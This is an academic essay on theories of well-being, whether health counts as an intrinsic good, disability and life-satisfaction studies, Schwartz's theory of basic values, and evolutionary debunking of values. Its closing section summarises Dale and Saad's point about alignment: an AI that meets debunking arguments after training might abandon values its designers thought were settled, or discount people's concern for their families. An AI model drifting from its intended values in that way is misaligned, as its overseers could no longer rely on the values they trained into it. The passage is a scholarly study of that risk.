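Informed-desire theories also assume that there is a fact about what a person would want if she knew everything relevant. David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubt this. To compare all the lives open to her, a person would have to know what each is like from the inside, but knowing some lives this way rules out knowing others. For example, someone who has never imagined life outside her closed religious community can no longer experience that life in the same way once she has lived in Manhattan.

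Sobel considers having her live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and remember them all at the end. But she would then remember the sheltered life as someone who has also lived hundreds of others, and she might judge it quite differently from how she did while living it. He adds that a self with so much experience might pity the actual person, much as we would pity ourselves after severe brain damage, and might even think the person would be better off dead.

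Rosati questions the informed self's authority. Taking in all that information would change a person's character, so her informed self may not share her tastes and concerns, and it is then unclear why its wishes should decide what is good for her. We could stipulate that the informed self keeps the parts of her character that matter, but we would then need to know which parts those are, and that looks like another question about what is good for her.

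A desire theorist can reply that the cellist only has to compare life with the pills and life without them, not rank every possible life. He can imagine both reasonably well without becoming someone else, and almost any informed version of him would make the same choice. This reply works best for questions like his, where nearly everyone's other projects depend on the same bodily functions. It works much less well for choosing between a monastery and a garden, or deciding how many years of health a great novel is worth.

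### Plugging in

Hedonists avoid the problem of mistaken desires by counting only pleasure and pain. Robert Nozick (1974) objected to their theory by imagining an experience machine that could give someone whatever experiences she liked for the rest of her life, such as writing a great novel, without her knowing that they weren't real. Most people say they wouldn't plug in. Refusing makes sense on a desire theory, because someone who wants to write a novel doesn't get what she wants by hallucinating one.

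Hedonists can answer that the reaction is useful. People get more pleasure from reading or playing games if they don't think of them as means to pleasure, so the belief that real achievement matters may make them happier even if it's false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that philosophers dismiss hedonism too quickly because of this one example. But hedonists also have to show that the belief is false, and its usefulness doesn't show that.

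Nozick's machine also separates pleasure from the body. If experiences are good only to the extent that they are pleasant, the condition of a person's body in the machine matters only while it affects her experiences. Wasted muscles would be no loss to someone who felt as if she were running. Hedonism can therefore define what is good for a person without mentioning bodily needs, although thirst is unpleasant and eating is pleasant partly because our bodies need water and food. Applying hedonism outside the machine still requires attention to those needs, because people who neglect their bodies usually end up in pain.

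### Sleep or $60,000

Hedonism and desire theories disagree when people want something other than what would make them happiest. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) measured how often this happens in hypothetical choices. They surveyed 1,066 people in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 students at Cornell University.

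One of the survey's thirteen scenarios offers two jobs. The first pays $80,000 and allows seven and a half hours of sleep a night. The second pays $140,000, but its unusual hours allow only about six. In the main version of the survey, respondents said both which job they would choose and which they thought would give them a happier or more satisfying life.

| Sample | Chose the job they thought would make them happier | Expected to be happier with more sleep, chose more money | Expected to be happier with more money, chose more sleep |
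| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denver | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| National | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Cornell | 75% | 23% | 1% |

Across all the scenarios, people's choices matched their predictions of what would make them happier 83% of the time. However, in all seven scenarios that set money against something else, such as time or being near friends, people favoured money more in their choices than in their predictions. As a check, Benjamin and colleagues also offered students an apple or an orange, where little except enjoyment was at stake, and only 5% of those who expected one fruit to make them happier chose the other. When they put the two questions to separate groups, the average gap shrank from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points, so some of the mismatch probably came from asking the same person both questions.

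They also asked the students how each option would affect eleven other parts of their lives. Expected happiness was by far the best predictor of choice, but sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status also helped to explain it. Health did not, once they had accounted for expected happiness. This is weak evidence that people care about health only because it makes them happy, since the students' median age was 21 and no scenario asked them to choose directly between health and happiness. When Adler and colleagues asked for that choice, about half of the answers favoured health.

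Later studies looked at real decisions. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014), in *Can marginal rates of substitution be inferred from happiness data?*, surveyed 561 US medical students who had just submitted their rankings of hospital training posts. The students' choices implied substantially different trade-offs between features of the posts, such as prestige, than their predictions of their own well-being did.

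In *Do People Seek To Maximize Their Subjective Well-Being*, Fleurbaey and Schwandt (2016) asked Americans whether they could think of feasible changes that would raise their well-being score. About 40% could think of easy ones, but only 10 to 15% of all respondents would refuse to make the changes because they had other goals, mostly concerning their relatives or their own future. Fleurbaey and Schwandt conclude that close to 90% of people try to maximise their well-being as the survey measures it. They call this an upper bound, because a person who can't think of an improvement may have other goals that happen to favour the life she already has.

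The people who sacrificed some well-being for other goals reported more well-being than those who didn't. Fleurbaey and Schwandt suggest that sacrifices increase well-being later, and that people who are badly off aren't able to make them. If the second explanation is right, a poor man may seem from his choices to care only about his present satisfaction when he has nothing to spare for his children or his old age.

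## Must a list of objective goods include health?

If friendship is on an objective list theorist's list, it is good for a poor man even if he has never had time to want it, so the theorist doesn't have to work out his good from his choices. But the theorist does have to decide what goes on the list, and health is an obvious candidate. In *The Desirability of the Good*, Reichlin (2025) quotes Fletcher's remark that people asked what they ultimately want for themselves and their loved ones typically name health, pleasure, friendship, knowledge and achievement, though Fletcher's own list leaves out health.

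The legal philosopher John Finnis published a list of seven basic goods in 1980. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics* compares his list with several others. Nussbaum (2007), in *Human Rights and Human Capabilities*, lists ten "central human capabilities", which are things a person should be able to do or be.

| List | Items | Names life or bodily health? |
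| --- | --- | --- |
| Finnis | life, knowledge, aesthetic appreciation, play, friendship, practical reasonableness, religion | life |
| Nussbaum | life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; other species; play; control over one's environment | both |
| Fletcher | achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect, virtue | neither |

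The first item on Finnis's list, "life", includes bodily health, freedom from pain and the transmission of life by procreation, according to INFLIBNET's *20th Century Syntheses of Positivism and Natural Law*. So it covers several bodily needs, as well as procreation, which every population needs to survive.

The lists also have different purposes. Finnis is looking for the basic reasons for human action, Nussbaum for what governments owe people, and Fletcher only for what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers with Fletcher's purpose often leave health out. In *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, Rice (2013) gives loving relationships, knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure as examples, and *The Elements of Well-Being* gives nearly the same ones. Neither set is meant to be complete, but it is a little surprising that both omit health.

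### Two brothers and a tumour

One reason to leave health out is that it may be good only as a means. A surgeon's steady hands earn her a living, but she would be no worse off if the money came from somewhere else. Health may also be a condition of the other goods, since a person in a coma cannot keep up a friendship. Either way, a list that included health would count it twice, once on its own and once in the friendships and achievements it makes possible. Fletcher makes this argument about knowledge. He thinks it looks like a separate good only because people achieve something or exercise a virtue when they acquire it.

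He also proposes a test in which we imagine two people who have exactly the same goods, then give one of them something extra. If that person now seems better off, the extra thing may belong on the list. To test health this way, we need a disease that affects none of a person's other goods. Autopsies often find small prostate cancers in old men who died of something else, so suppose two brothers live to eighty-four and die in the same car crash. They had equally good friendships, work and pleasures, and neither ever felt ill, but one had a tumour that nobody knew about. It's hard to see how his life was any worse for him than his brother's.

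Fletcher accepts that such tests give only defeasible evidence, and a defender of health could say that a tiny tumour does a tiny amount of harm. But the result seems the same for a more serious condition. Suppose one brother's heart was so badly formed that running for a bus would have killed him, but he never ran for one. This case is more disturbing, probably because he could so easily have died, but his life still contained everything his brother's did.

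Reichlin thinks health is good in itself, partly because even an unnoticed disease can make a life worse by reducing the person's chances of good experiences. But someone who thought health was only a means to good experiences would give the same reason. Reichlin also argues that we hardly notice our health while we have it, but see its value very clearly when we lose it. This is true, but a sick person usually loses sleep, appetite and work as well, so it's unclear which loss she is noticing.

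The argument from loss relies on one of five conditions that Reichlin thinks a good must meet to be on the list. Most people must want it, those who have it must welcome it, the satisfaction must last, people must be able to learn to appreciate it, and they must miss it when it's gone. Money comes uncomfortably close to meeting all five. Reichlin might deny that the satisfaction it brings lasts, but people who have paid off a mortgage seem to stay pleased about it for years.

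Grisez, Boyle and Finnis (1987) offer a different defence in *Practical Principles, Moral Truth, and Ultimate Ends*. They find the basic goods by asking people why they do things until the reasons run out. People choose to eat for the sake of life or fellowship, but life, in which the paper includes health and safety, needs no further reason. The three claim that anyone who argues that life is merely instrumental must hold an indefensible dualism about the person. Their reasoning is apparently that I can use my car as a means because it is separate from me, but I am a living body, so my life can't be merely something I use.

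Someone could agree that people are organisms and still think they benefit only from what they do and feel. A permanently unconscious patient is a hard case for Grisez and colleagues, because she is alive and most of her organs may be healthy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, natural law theorists disagree about whether merely being alive is good in itself, or only life above a certain level of vitality.

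### Normal function or complete well-being

Whether the brother with the tumour was unhealthy depends on what health is. In *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977), Christopher Boorse defined it by what each part of the body typically contributes to survival and reproduction in organisms of the same species, sex and age group. An organism is healthy if all its parts are ready to make their contributions with at least typical efficiency, and it has a disease if an internal state reduces some part's ability below that level. On this definition, the brother had a disease if the tumour impaired the normal working of his prostate, however well he felt.

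Boorse meant his definition to be free of values, and biologists can apply it to tapeworms without valuing the tapeworms' health. Elselijn Kingma (2007) objected that his choice of comparison groups needs a justification. If we compared people with Down's syndrome only with others of the same sex and age who also have it, some conditions that Boorse counts as diseases would be normal. She argued that biological facts alone don't determine which groups we should use.

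Even if Boorse can answer Kingma, his definition doesn't explain why health is good. A man who has had a vasectomy no longer makes the typical contribution to reproduction, and he may be happy about that. Boorse accepted that whether a condition is undesirable is a separate question. So the content of a list that included health in his sense would depend on biology, but his definition gives no reason to include health.

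The constitution of the World Health Organization, which came into force in 1948, defines health as "complete physical, mental and social well-being" and not merely the absence of disease. If "well-being" here has its philosophical sense, health includes every good that belongs on the list. Fletcher's six goods would all be parts of health, and a widow would be unhealthy for as long as she grieved. No list of goods could then be independent of health, but this would follow from the definition alone and would teach us nothing new about friendship or how the body works.

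Machteld Huber and colleagues (2011) objected that the word "complete" would make most of us count as unhealthy most of the time. They suggested describing health as the ability to adapt and to manage one's own life. By that standard, a woman who keeps her diabetes under control may be healthy.

### From oaks to people

A list that doesn't mention health can still depend on biology if human nature explains why its items are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two views. On the Aristotelian view, the good for an oak, a dog or a person is whatever completes a thing of that kind. On the Platonic view, knowledge and beauty are good in themselves, and human nature only determines how much of them people can achieve. So human nature determines which goods belong on the list only on the Aristotelian view.

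Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) is Aristotelian in this sense. Hurka holds that a good human life develops the properties essential to human beings, which he thinks are a certain kind of body and the capacity for theoretical and practical reasoning. Physical perfection begins with a body that works properly and extends to athletic achievement, so health is included. But Hurka distinguishes this account of an excellent life from an account of well-being, so an invalid's life could be less excellent, in his sense, without being worse for her.

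Richard Kraut's *What Is Good and Why* (2007) is about what is good *for* someone. In his view, living things flourish by developing and exercising their natural powers. Human powers are physical, cognitive, emotional, sensory and social, and a person must also enjoy exercising them to flourish. On this account, illness is bad for a child in much the same way that drought is bad for a sapling.

Philippa Foot's *Natural Goodness* (2001) sets out the step from plants and animals to people in the most detail. She begins with general statements about a kind of living thing, such as that oaks have deep roots or that owls see in the dark. These aren't statistical claims, and they can be true even if many individuals are exceptions. Some describe features that help the species feed, defend itself or reproduce. Foot assumes that the blue patch on a blue tit's head doesn't help in any of these ways,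 so a blue tit without one isn't defective. But an owl that can't see in the dark is defective, and so is a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt.

Foot thinks we judge people in the same way, although human good involves much more than survival and reproduction. People can't live well unless they can rely on one another's promises. Someone who breaks promises without hesitation therefore has a defect of will, just as the owl has a defect of sight.

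Being a good specimen may not be good for the specimen. A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, even though it may have been an excellent bee. Foot's standards can also depend on the good of a group, as in her example of the wolf. Rosalind Hursthouse (1999), who developed a similar theory, judges social animals by how well their traits serve four ends: the individual's survival, the continuance of the species, characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of the social group. The second and fourth are population-level goals. So if honesty is a virtue because it contributes to these ends, the content of the claim that honesty is a virtue depends on population-level goals, even if nobody mentions them.

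A common objection is that Foot's theory makes childlessness a defect. An oak that never produces an acorn is defective, and a woman without children has also failed to reproduce. Foot replied that being unable to have children is a defect but choosing not to have them needn't be, because human good differs from the good of plants and animals. The demands of a person's work, for example, may give her good reason not to have a family. This is the right answer about childlessness, but it weakens the comparison with oaks. We can tell what is wrong with an oak by finding out how oaks live, but to judge whether a person's life is defective we also have to know which of her reasons are good.

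Another objection is that natural traits can be bad. Bernard Williams (1972) pointed out that the things that distinguish human beings from other animals include despoiling the environment and killing for fun. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people seem as naturally inclined towards power and prestige as towards knowledge, yet natural law theorists leave power and prestige off their lists. Male lions that take over a pride often kill the cubs, which helps them father their own. If some equally ugly trait turned out to serve human reproduction, Foot would apparently have to call it good.

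One reply is that Foot is asking what part a trait plays in the life of a species, not what made it spread. This helps with traits left over from our evolutionary past, but not with an ugly trait that is still useful. Hursthouse replies that the characteristically human way of living is to do what we can rightly see reason to do, so a trait isn't good just because it's widespread. But Scott Woodcock (2006) argued that theories of this kind must either approve of whatever traits biology supports or rely on some other standard to reject the ugly ones. Hursthouse seems to rely on another standard. That may be sensible, but it means that biology determines much less of what is good for people than the example of oaks suggested.

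People may not need biology to discover what is good, even if human nature explains why it's good. Grisez and colleagues deny that anyone can derive a reason for action from facts about human nature alone. They think we recognise the basic goods directly, prompted by our experience of natural inclinations, such as the inclination to stay alive. We then need biology to find out how to stay healthy. So their list includes a bodily need, health, but on their view we can recognise it as good largely without biology.

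### The indifferent cellist

If health is on the list, healthy arteries are good for a cellist even if he doesn't care about them. That may conflict with Railton's requirement that a person's good be able to attract him if he is rational and informed. Railton thought a conception of a person's good would be "intolerably alienated" if that good might not appeal to the person at all.

Fletcher meets this requirement by choosing goods that already involve the person's attitudes. Having a friend involves feeling some affection, and achieving something involves having aimed at it. Health doesn't depend on attitudes in this way, since kidneys work just as well in people who have never thought about them. Fletcher doesn't discuss health, but if he added it, his list would lose one of its main attractions, which is that every good on it involves the person's attitudes.

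Railton's requirement needn't exclude health, since something can appeal to a person even if he would give it up for something else. The novelist who ruins her health for her book may still wish she didn't have to. Reichlin adds that most reasonable people come to value the goods on the list once they have experienced them, and accepts that a few never will. Kraut's answer is neater, because on his theory a physical power contributes to flourishing only if the person enjoys exercising it. But that makes running and swimming goods, and leaves out a prostate that causes no trouble.

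The cellist might well change his mind about his arteries after a small stroke. Health has more trouble meeting Railton's requirement when someone knows exactly what she is missing and still doesn't want it. Some deaf people say they wouldn't choose to hear, and they aren't obviously confused or badly informed.

### What disabled people report

In *The Disability Paradox* (1999), Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% described their quality of life as good or excellent. The paradox is that outsiders expect such lives to be bad. The interviewees explained their quality of life in terms of a balance between body, mind and spirit, and good relationships with other people. These ratings show that a serious impairment is compatible with a life that seems good to the person living it, although nearly half of the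 group didn't rate theirs that highly.

A more extreme case is locked-in syndrome, in which a conscious person is almost completely paralysed and usually communicates by moving the eyes. Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues (2011) contacted 168 members of a French patients' association. Of the 65 who gave usable answers about their quality of life, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy. But the unhappiest patients may have been less likely to reply.

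Studies that follow people over time are less encouraging. Richard Lucas (2007) used large annual surveys of the same people in Germany and Britain, and found that life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations when people became disabled and recovered very little afterwards. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008), using British data, estimated that people regained about half of the loss after a moderate disability and about 30% after a severe one. These findings don't contradict Albrecht and Devlieger's, because a person's satisfaction can fall a long way and still be fairly high.

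It's harder to say what causes the fall. A man who loses the use of his legs may also lose his job, live with pain and be unable to get into his friends' houses. These averages don't show how much of the loss would remain if he had kept his job and his friends had ramps. The worry about adaptive preferences applies too, though most people in these surveys who became disabled noticed that something had got worse.

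In *The Minority Body* (2016), Elizabeth Barnes argues that physical disability is a "mere difference". It can deprive a person of particular goods, as deafness deprives someone of music, but in her view it doesn't by itself make a person worse off overall. Being male also rules out some valuable experiences, such as pregnancy, but few people think men are worse off for that reason alone. Barnes accepts that many disabled people are worse off, but she thinks this may be because of how others treat them.

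Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu (2016) object that if disability were a mere difference, causing a disability would apparently be no worse than causing any other neutral change. Barnes had already argued that it is usually wrong to change someone's body drastically without permission, even if the person ends up no worse off, because the change itself is disruptive and isn't ours to make. This explains well why nobody may deafen an adult. It is less helpful when a woman planning a pregnancy could take folic acid to reduce the risk of spina bifida, because no one exists yet whose settled life she would disrupt by not taking it. Most people think she has a strong reason to take it, and Barnes has to explain that reason without saying that spina bifida in itself would make her child's life worse.

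This dispute matters for the choice between definitions of health. Deaf people's hearing is below the level typical of the species, so they are not fully healthy in Boorse's sense. If health in that sense were good in itself, every deaf person would lack a basic good, however well her life was going. The surveys can't rule this out, since they measure how people feel about their lives, not what is good for them. But the surveys, like the case of the two brothers, make more sense if the things that matter are those impairments often take away, such as freedom from pain or time with friends, rather than normal function itself.

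### Fasting and starving

Sen and Nussbaum's capabilities approach includes health without requiring anyone to be healthy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the approach replaced needs in global policy in the late 1980s. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished, and a capability is a real opportunity to do or be it. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) repeats Sen's example of two people who aren't eating, one because he is fasting and the other because he is starving. Their nutritional functioning is the same, but only the person who is fasting could eat.

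If physical health were a basic need, as it is for Doyal and Gough, and governments had to see that people met it, their aim would be health itself. Nussbaum wants governments to promote health capabilities instead. She thinks there is a "huge moral difference" between the two aims, because only the second lets people choose how to live. She wants every citizen to be above a threshold level of each capability, whatever the total or average in the population. Richard Arneson, who also uses the capabilities approach, thinks that governments should use their power to make people adopt healthy habits. Nussbaum rejects this for adults but allows compulsion for children, who have to go to school now if they are to have real choices later.

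The distinction between having the capability for health and being healthy is harder to maintain than the equivalent distinction for voting. Someone who has ignored every election for thirty years can still choose to vote in the next one, but nobody can simply choose to have a healthy liver after thirty years of heavy drinking. Nussbaum says that a person's capabilities depend partly on her bodily condition, and that people can lose a capability if they have no opportunity to use it. So a government that wants people to have the capability for health throughout their lives has some reason to care whether they are healthy now.

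The approach also gives a different answer about the brother with the bad heart. He never wanted to run for a bus, but he couldn't have done so safely, and Nussbaum thinks options have value apart from the use people make of them. Reichlin's point about lost possibilities makes more sense here than it did as an argument about experiences.

But Nussbaum's list covers only what a just society owes its members. She deliberately leaves the rest of what is good for people to their own religious and philosophical views. The novelist who skips meals to finish her book has food at home and a doctor nearby, so on Nussbaum's account she has no complaint against her government about food or medical care. That leaves open whether she is ruining her life.

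## If values grew out of bodily and group needs, does that settle what they are?

While Finnis and Nussbaum asked what people have reason to want, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz studied what people around the world actually value. He traces every value on his list to a need. Schwartz explains in *Basic Human Values* that all human beings have to cope with three requirements: their needs as biological organisms, the conditions for coordinating with other people, and the survival and welfare of their groups. People can work together to meet these requirements only if they can talk about them, so they represent the requirements in thought and language as values.

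If Schwartz is right, human values didn't arise independently of bodily needs or population-level goals. He derives ten values, most from more than one requirement.

| Value | What it aims at | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-direction | independent thought and action | individual needs, interaction |
| Stimulation | excitement, novelty and challenge | individual needs |
| Hedonism | pleasure | individual needs |
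| Achievement | success by social standards | interaction, group welfare |
| Power | status, and control over people and resources | interaction, group welfare |
| Security | safety and stability of society, relationships and self | all three |
| Conformity | restraint of impulses that might upset others | interaction, group welfare |
| Tradition | respect for inherited customs and ideas | group welfare |
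| Benevolence | the welfare of people one is close to | all three |
| Universalism | the welfare of all people, and of nature | individual needs, group welfare |

Some of the derivations are simple. Eating when hungry is pleasant, so people value pleasure. A group whose members acted on every impulse would soon fall apart, so people value restraint. The derivation of universalism has more steps. Schwartz thinks people acquire this value only when they deal with outsiders and notice that natural resources are limited. They then realise that neglecting strangers or forests could threaten their own survival.

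Schwartz traces self-direction partly to what he calls an organism's need for mastery. People can survive without mastery, so it is a need only in a broad sense. That sense seems to require some standard of what it is for a person to function well. If so, Schwartz has partly derived self-direction from another value.

The wording of the ten values is fairly independent of the body but less independent of populations, since the definition of universalism includes the welfare of all people and the definition of security includes the stability of society.

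### Around the circle

Schwartz also predicts which values are compatible and which conflict. Acting on one value can make it harder to act on another, as when someone who moves abroad for excitement has to miss the family's religious festivals. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. Power is next to achievement and roughly opposite universalism and benevolence.

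Researchers test this with questionnaires. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 56 or 57 items, such as "equality (equal opportunity for all)", as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). A second questionnaire describes 40 people by what matters to them and asks respondents how similar they are to each. It works better for children and for people whose schooling didn't emphasise abstract questions. Researchers then use a computer to calculate how strongly the ratings of each pair of items correlate and to place items with similar patterns of ratings close together on a flat map. If the theory is right, the items for each value will have their own region of the map, and the regions will follow one another in the predicted order.

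Schwartz and Bilsky (1987), in *Toward A Universal Psychological Structure of Human Values*, tested an early version on 455 people in Israel and 331 in Germany, and found the regions they had predicted in both countries. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, used 97 samples from 44 countries, and later evidence covered 67 nations and then 82 countries. To check whether the list was missing any values, researchers in 18 countries added items they thought mattered locally. The new items correlated with the existing values as expected, and no eleventh value appeared.

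The circle also implies a pattern in how values correlate with other variables. If age correlates most positively with tradition, the correlation should fall steadily in both directions from tradition to the opposite side of the circle. Among about 35,000 people in 20 European Social Survey countries, the correlation was 0.33 for tradition and, going one way, 0.26 for security, −0.26 for achievement and −0.37 for stimulation. Going the other way, it was 0.15 for universalism and −0.08 for self-direction. The order was as predicted, except that benevolence and universalism were very slightly reversed.

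The values people report are also somewhat related to how they act. Schwartz had 90 Israeli students play a game in which they could give up a little money so that an unidentified member of their group would receive more. Among students who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% gave up the money, compared with 35% to 43% in each of the other rating groups.

All this is good evidence for the structure, but it hardly tests whether the values derive from needs. Novelty would conflict with tradition wherever the two values came from, so the circle would probably look much the same if people had learned all ten values from earlier generations for no biological reason. It is also unclear how tightly the three requirements determine the list. In 1987, Schwartz and Bilsky derived only eight kinds of value from them, including one called "maturity" that isn't among the later ten. People recognise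 the same values almost everywhere, which fits the idea that universal needs produced them but doesn't show which need produced which value.

The effects of hardship are more direct evidence. People usually give more importance to values they can easily act on and less to those they can't, rather like Elster's fox. For example, people whose jobs give them freedom come to care more about self-direction. But Schwartz reports the opposite pattern for security and power, which he connects with material well-being. People who live through economic hardship and upheaval rate these values higher than people who live in comfort. This suggests that unmet needs affect what people value. It also makes Nussbaum's malnourished women, who hadn't protested about their lack of clean water, look less typical of poor people.

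Needs can affect how highly people rank a value, but values closer to bodily needs need not rank higher. Schwartz and Bardi's *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (2001) compared average rankings from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 nations, schoolteachers in 56 and university students in 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism consistently ranked highest. Security, conformity, achievement and hedonism were in the middle, and stimulation, tradition and power came last. In 83% of the samples, the ranking correlated at least 0.80 with the overall ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. So hedonism, which Schwartz derives entirely from individual needs, ranks below universalism, which he derives much less directly.

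Schwartz and Bardi explain the ranking of values by what it does for societies. Families depend on cooperation, for instance, and widespread competition for power would disrupt it. This is plausible, but it would have been easy to explain a different ranking. If tradition had come first, someone could have pointed out that shared customs hold groups together.

### Sweeteners and contraception

Schwartz says which needs our values respond to, but not how those needs could have produced them. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives an evolutionary explanation, using the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of a "vicarious selector". An animal that eats poisonous berries may die. But if it dislikes bitter tastes, it will spit the berries out first. The dislike is a vicarious selector because it acts in place of natural selection, eliminating the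 harmful behavior before it kills the animal.

More abstract selectors developed on top of these. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, whereas a person can imagine the pain and walk around the bush. Heylighen thinks people's sense of safety, fairness and beauty is also rooted in old instincts of this kind, though he has much less evidence for this than for the berry example. He also says the selectors don't combine into a single score for survival or reproduction. Each deals with its own part of the problem, and they can conflict.

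A stand-in for natural selection can also be wrong. Heylighen mentions fruit that tastes sweet but is poisonous. Selection removes animals that make such mistakes systematically, but it takes many generations, and cheap sugar has been around for only a few. The liking for sweet things that led our ancestors to ripe fruit and calories now leads many people to diabetes. People also like the sweetness rather than the calories, since an artificially sweetened drink can satisfy them with almost no energy in it.

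Contraception is a similar example for reproduction. People have sexual desires because ancestors with such desires left more descendants. A couple using contraception satisfy those desires while avoiding pregnancy, and they needn't be confused about what they want. Many people also want children, but usually a few they can bring up rather than as many as possible. If men cared about leaving as many descendants as possible, sperm banks wouldn't have to pay donors. Natural selection has no purposes, so "the goal of reproduction" is only a way of describing which traits spread. Even if we treat it as a goal, it isn't the goal of the people who have those traits.

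The evolutionary account therefore supports the view that values originated in biological needs, but counts against the view that their content depends on those needs. It also fits badly with part of Schwartz's derivation. Natural selection, as Heylighen describes it, favours organisms that look after themselves and their offspring, not ones that serve the survival of a group. Benevolence isn't hard to explain, because helping relatives spreads some of the helper's genes and helping people who return favours can benefit the helper. Tradition and universalism are harder to explain. Perhaps individuals did better in groups that functioned well, or groups with such values outlasted others and passed them on by teaching. Either explanation could be true, but neither follows from the fact that groups need to survive.

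### The baobab pill

Even if Schwartz and Heylighen are both right about where our values came from, we can still ask whether our values are really about survival, and whether whatever helped our ancestors survive is good. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume gave a reason to doubt that the second claim follows. He complained that writers on morality describe how things are and then, without explanation, begin to say how they ought to be. People care about their children because such caring helped genes to spread, but nothing follows from this about whether parents ought to care or whether their caring is a mistake.

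The first inference goes wrong in a different way, because a report of what someone values contains no "ought". If the novelist's ambition began with a need for affection, she may still want the book for its own sake, as Allport said of motives in general. We could test this by asking whether she would still write if she had all the affection she wanted. We can't learn the answer from her childhood, though it might lead us to ask the question.

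Judging a claim by its source is a common error, which philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, and nobody thinks the structure is wrong for that reason. But chemists had other evidence for the ring, and a belief's source matters a great deal when the belief has no other support.

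Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The discovery doesn't show that your belief is false, and one species of baobab is native to Australia. But you no longer have any reason to hold the belief until you look it up. Evolutionary debunking arguments try to discredit values in the same way. They claim that natural selection produced some or all of our values and would have done so whether or not those values were correct.

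A successful debunking argument gives us less reason to believe a claim about what is good, such as "Friendship is good for people," but it doesn't change what the claim means. Claims about values have the further problem that nobody knows what to check them against.

### Drifting to Bermuda

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) makes an argument of this kind against realists, who think some things are good or bad whatever attitudes we have or would have after reflection. Many objective list theorists are realists about the items on their lists.

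Street begins by observing that people nearly everywhere think they have reason to do what helps them survive, owe more to their own children than to strangers, and should return favours. Creatures with the opposite beliefs would have endangered themselves and attacked their young, and so left few descendants. She thinks our ancestors probably inherited something simpler than the beliefs themselves, like the pull a bird feels towards feeding its chicks, which culture and reflection then shaped. But if we had evolved more like social insects, we might now think a person's survival is good only so far as it is useful to the community.

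A realist has to say how natural selection's influence on our values is related to the truth about value. If there is no relation, Street says, forming our values under that influence is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We would arrive only by luck. A realist could answer that people can correct their values by reflecting on them. Street replies that we can only assess some of our values by relying on others, which natural selection also influenced.

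Alternatively, our values may be related to truths about value because knowing those truths helped our ancestors to survive. Derek Parfit suggested that natural selection might have favoured people for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. Street thinks this is poor science. The reflex of pulling a hand away from a hot surface is useful because it connects a situation with a helpful response. The belief that we should return favours is useful in the same way, and would be equally useful if there were no truths about value. So the explanation without such truths is simpler. It also explains why we have these particular values, whereas Parfit's explanation is only that they are true.

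The philosopher David Enoch (2011) replied that our values could match the truth about what is good even if that truth had no influence on natural selection. Two clocks can agree without affecting each other if someone set them both to the same time. Enoch assumes that survival is at least somewhat good, perhaps only because of what it makes possible. Natural selection led our ancestors to value things that helped them survive. If survival is good, many of those things were good too, which gives us a reasonable starting point for further reflection.

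One objection is that Enoch assumes the truth of one of the beliefs in question. He can answer that we also can't show that our eyes are reliable without relying on something we have seen, and few people distrust their eyesight for that reason. A more serious objection is that other creatures could use his argument. Intelligent bees might assume that only the good of the colony matters, observe that natural selection led them to value it, and conclude that their values were roughly right. They would disagree with us about whether a single life matters, and the argument doesn't help decide who is right. Enoch's reply shows that realists can consistently trust their values, but it doesn't give anyone else much reason to do so.

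The reply also makes a realist less independent of biology than he might have expected. Even if his list, like Fletcher's, includes no bodily needs, he could still have to appeal to the value of staying alive to explain why anyone should trust the list.

Street's own solution is to give up realism. She thinks that what is valuable for us depends on our attitudes, and on what they would be if we made them consistent through reflection. There is then no separate truth from which evolution could have distorted our values. The novelist has reason to finish her book if her attitudes support it after reflection, whatever produced them. On this view, values can be independent of needs in content even though natural selection shaped nearly all of them. The difficulty is that if we had evolved like lions, and male lions' attitudes to other males' cubs had survived reflection, killing stepchildren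 might have been right for us.

A more modest debunker can target only a few values. According to Dale and Saad, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines egoism but not universal benevolence, and other philosophers have made similar arguments against retribution and favouritism towards our own species. These arguments avoid the problem in Street's boat analogy because they let us rely on the values that evolution doesn't explain. But universal benevolence may just be our concern for friends and family applied more consistently, in which case it has an evolved source too.

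### When an AI meets the argument

Dale and Saad are mainly interested in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on the right values. They point out that even an unsound debunking argument matters for alignment, because a capable AI might accept it. Designers cannot avoid the issue by making the system follow human preferences, because people might want it to consider evidence about where their preferences came from, or to defer to experts who have considered it.

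They consider several ways this could go wrong. If an AI first encountered debunking arguments after training, it might change values its designers thought they had settled. If its designers trained it to accept every such argument, it would soon have few human values left. Training it to accept only good arguments is also risky, because an AI that learned to discount favouritism towards our species as a product of tribal instincts might go on to discount people's special concern for their friends and families.

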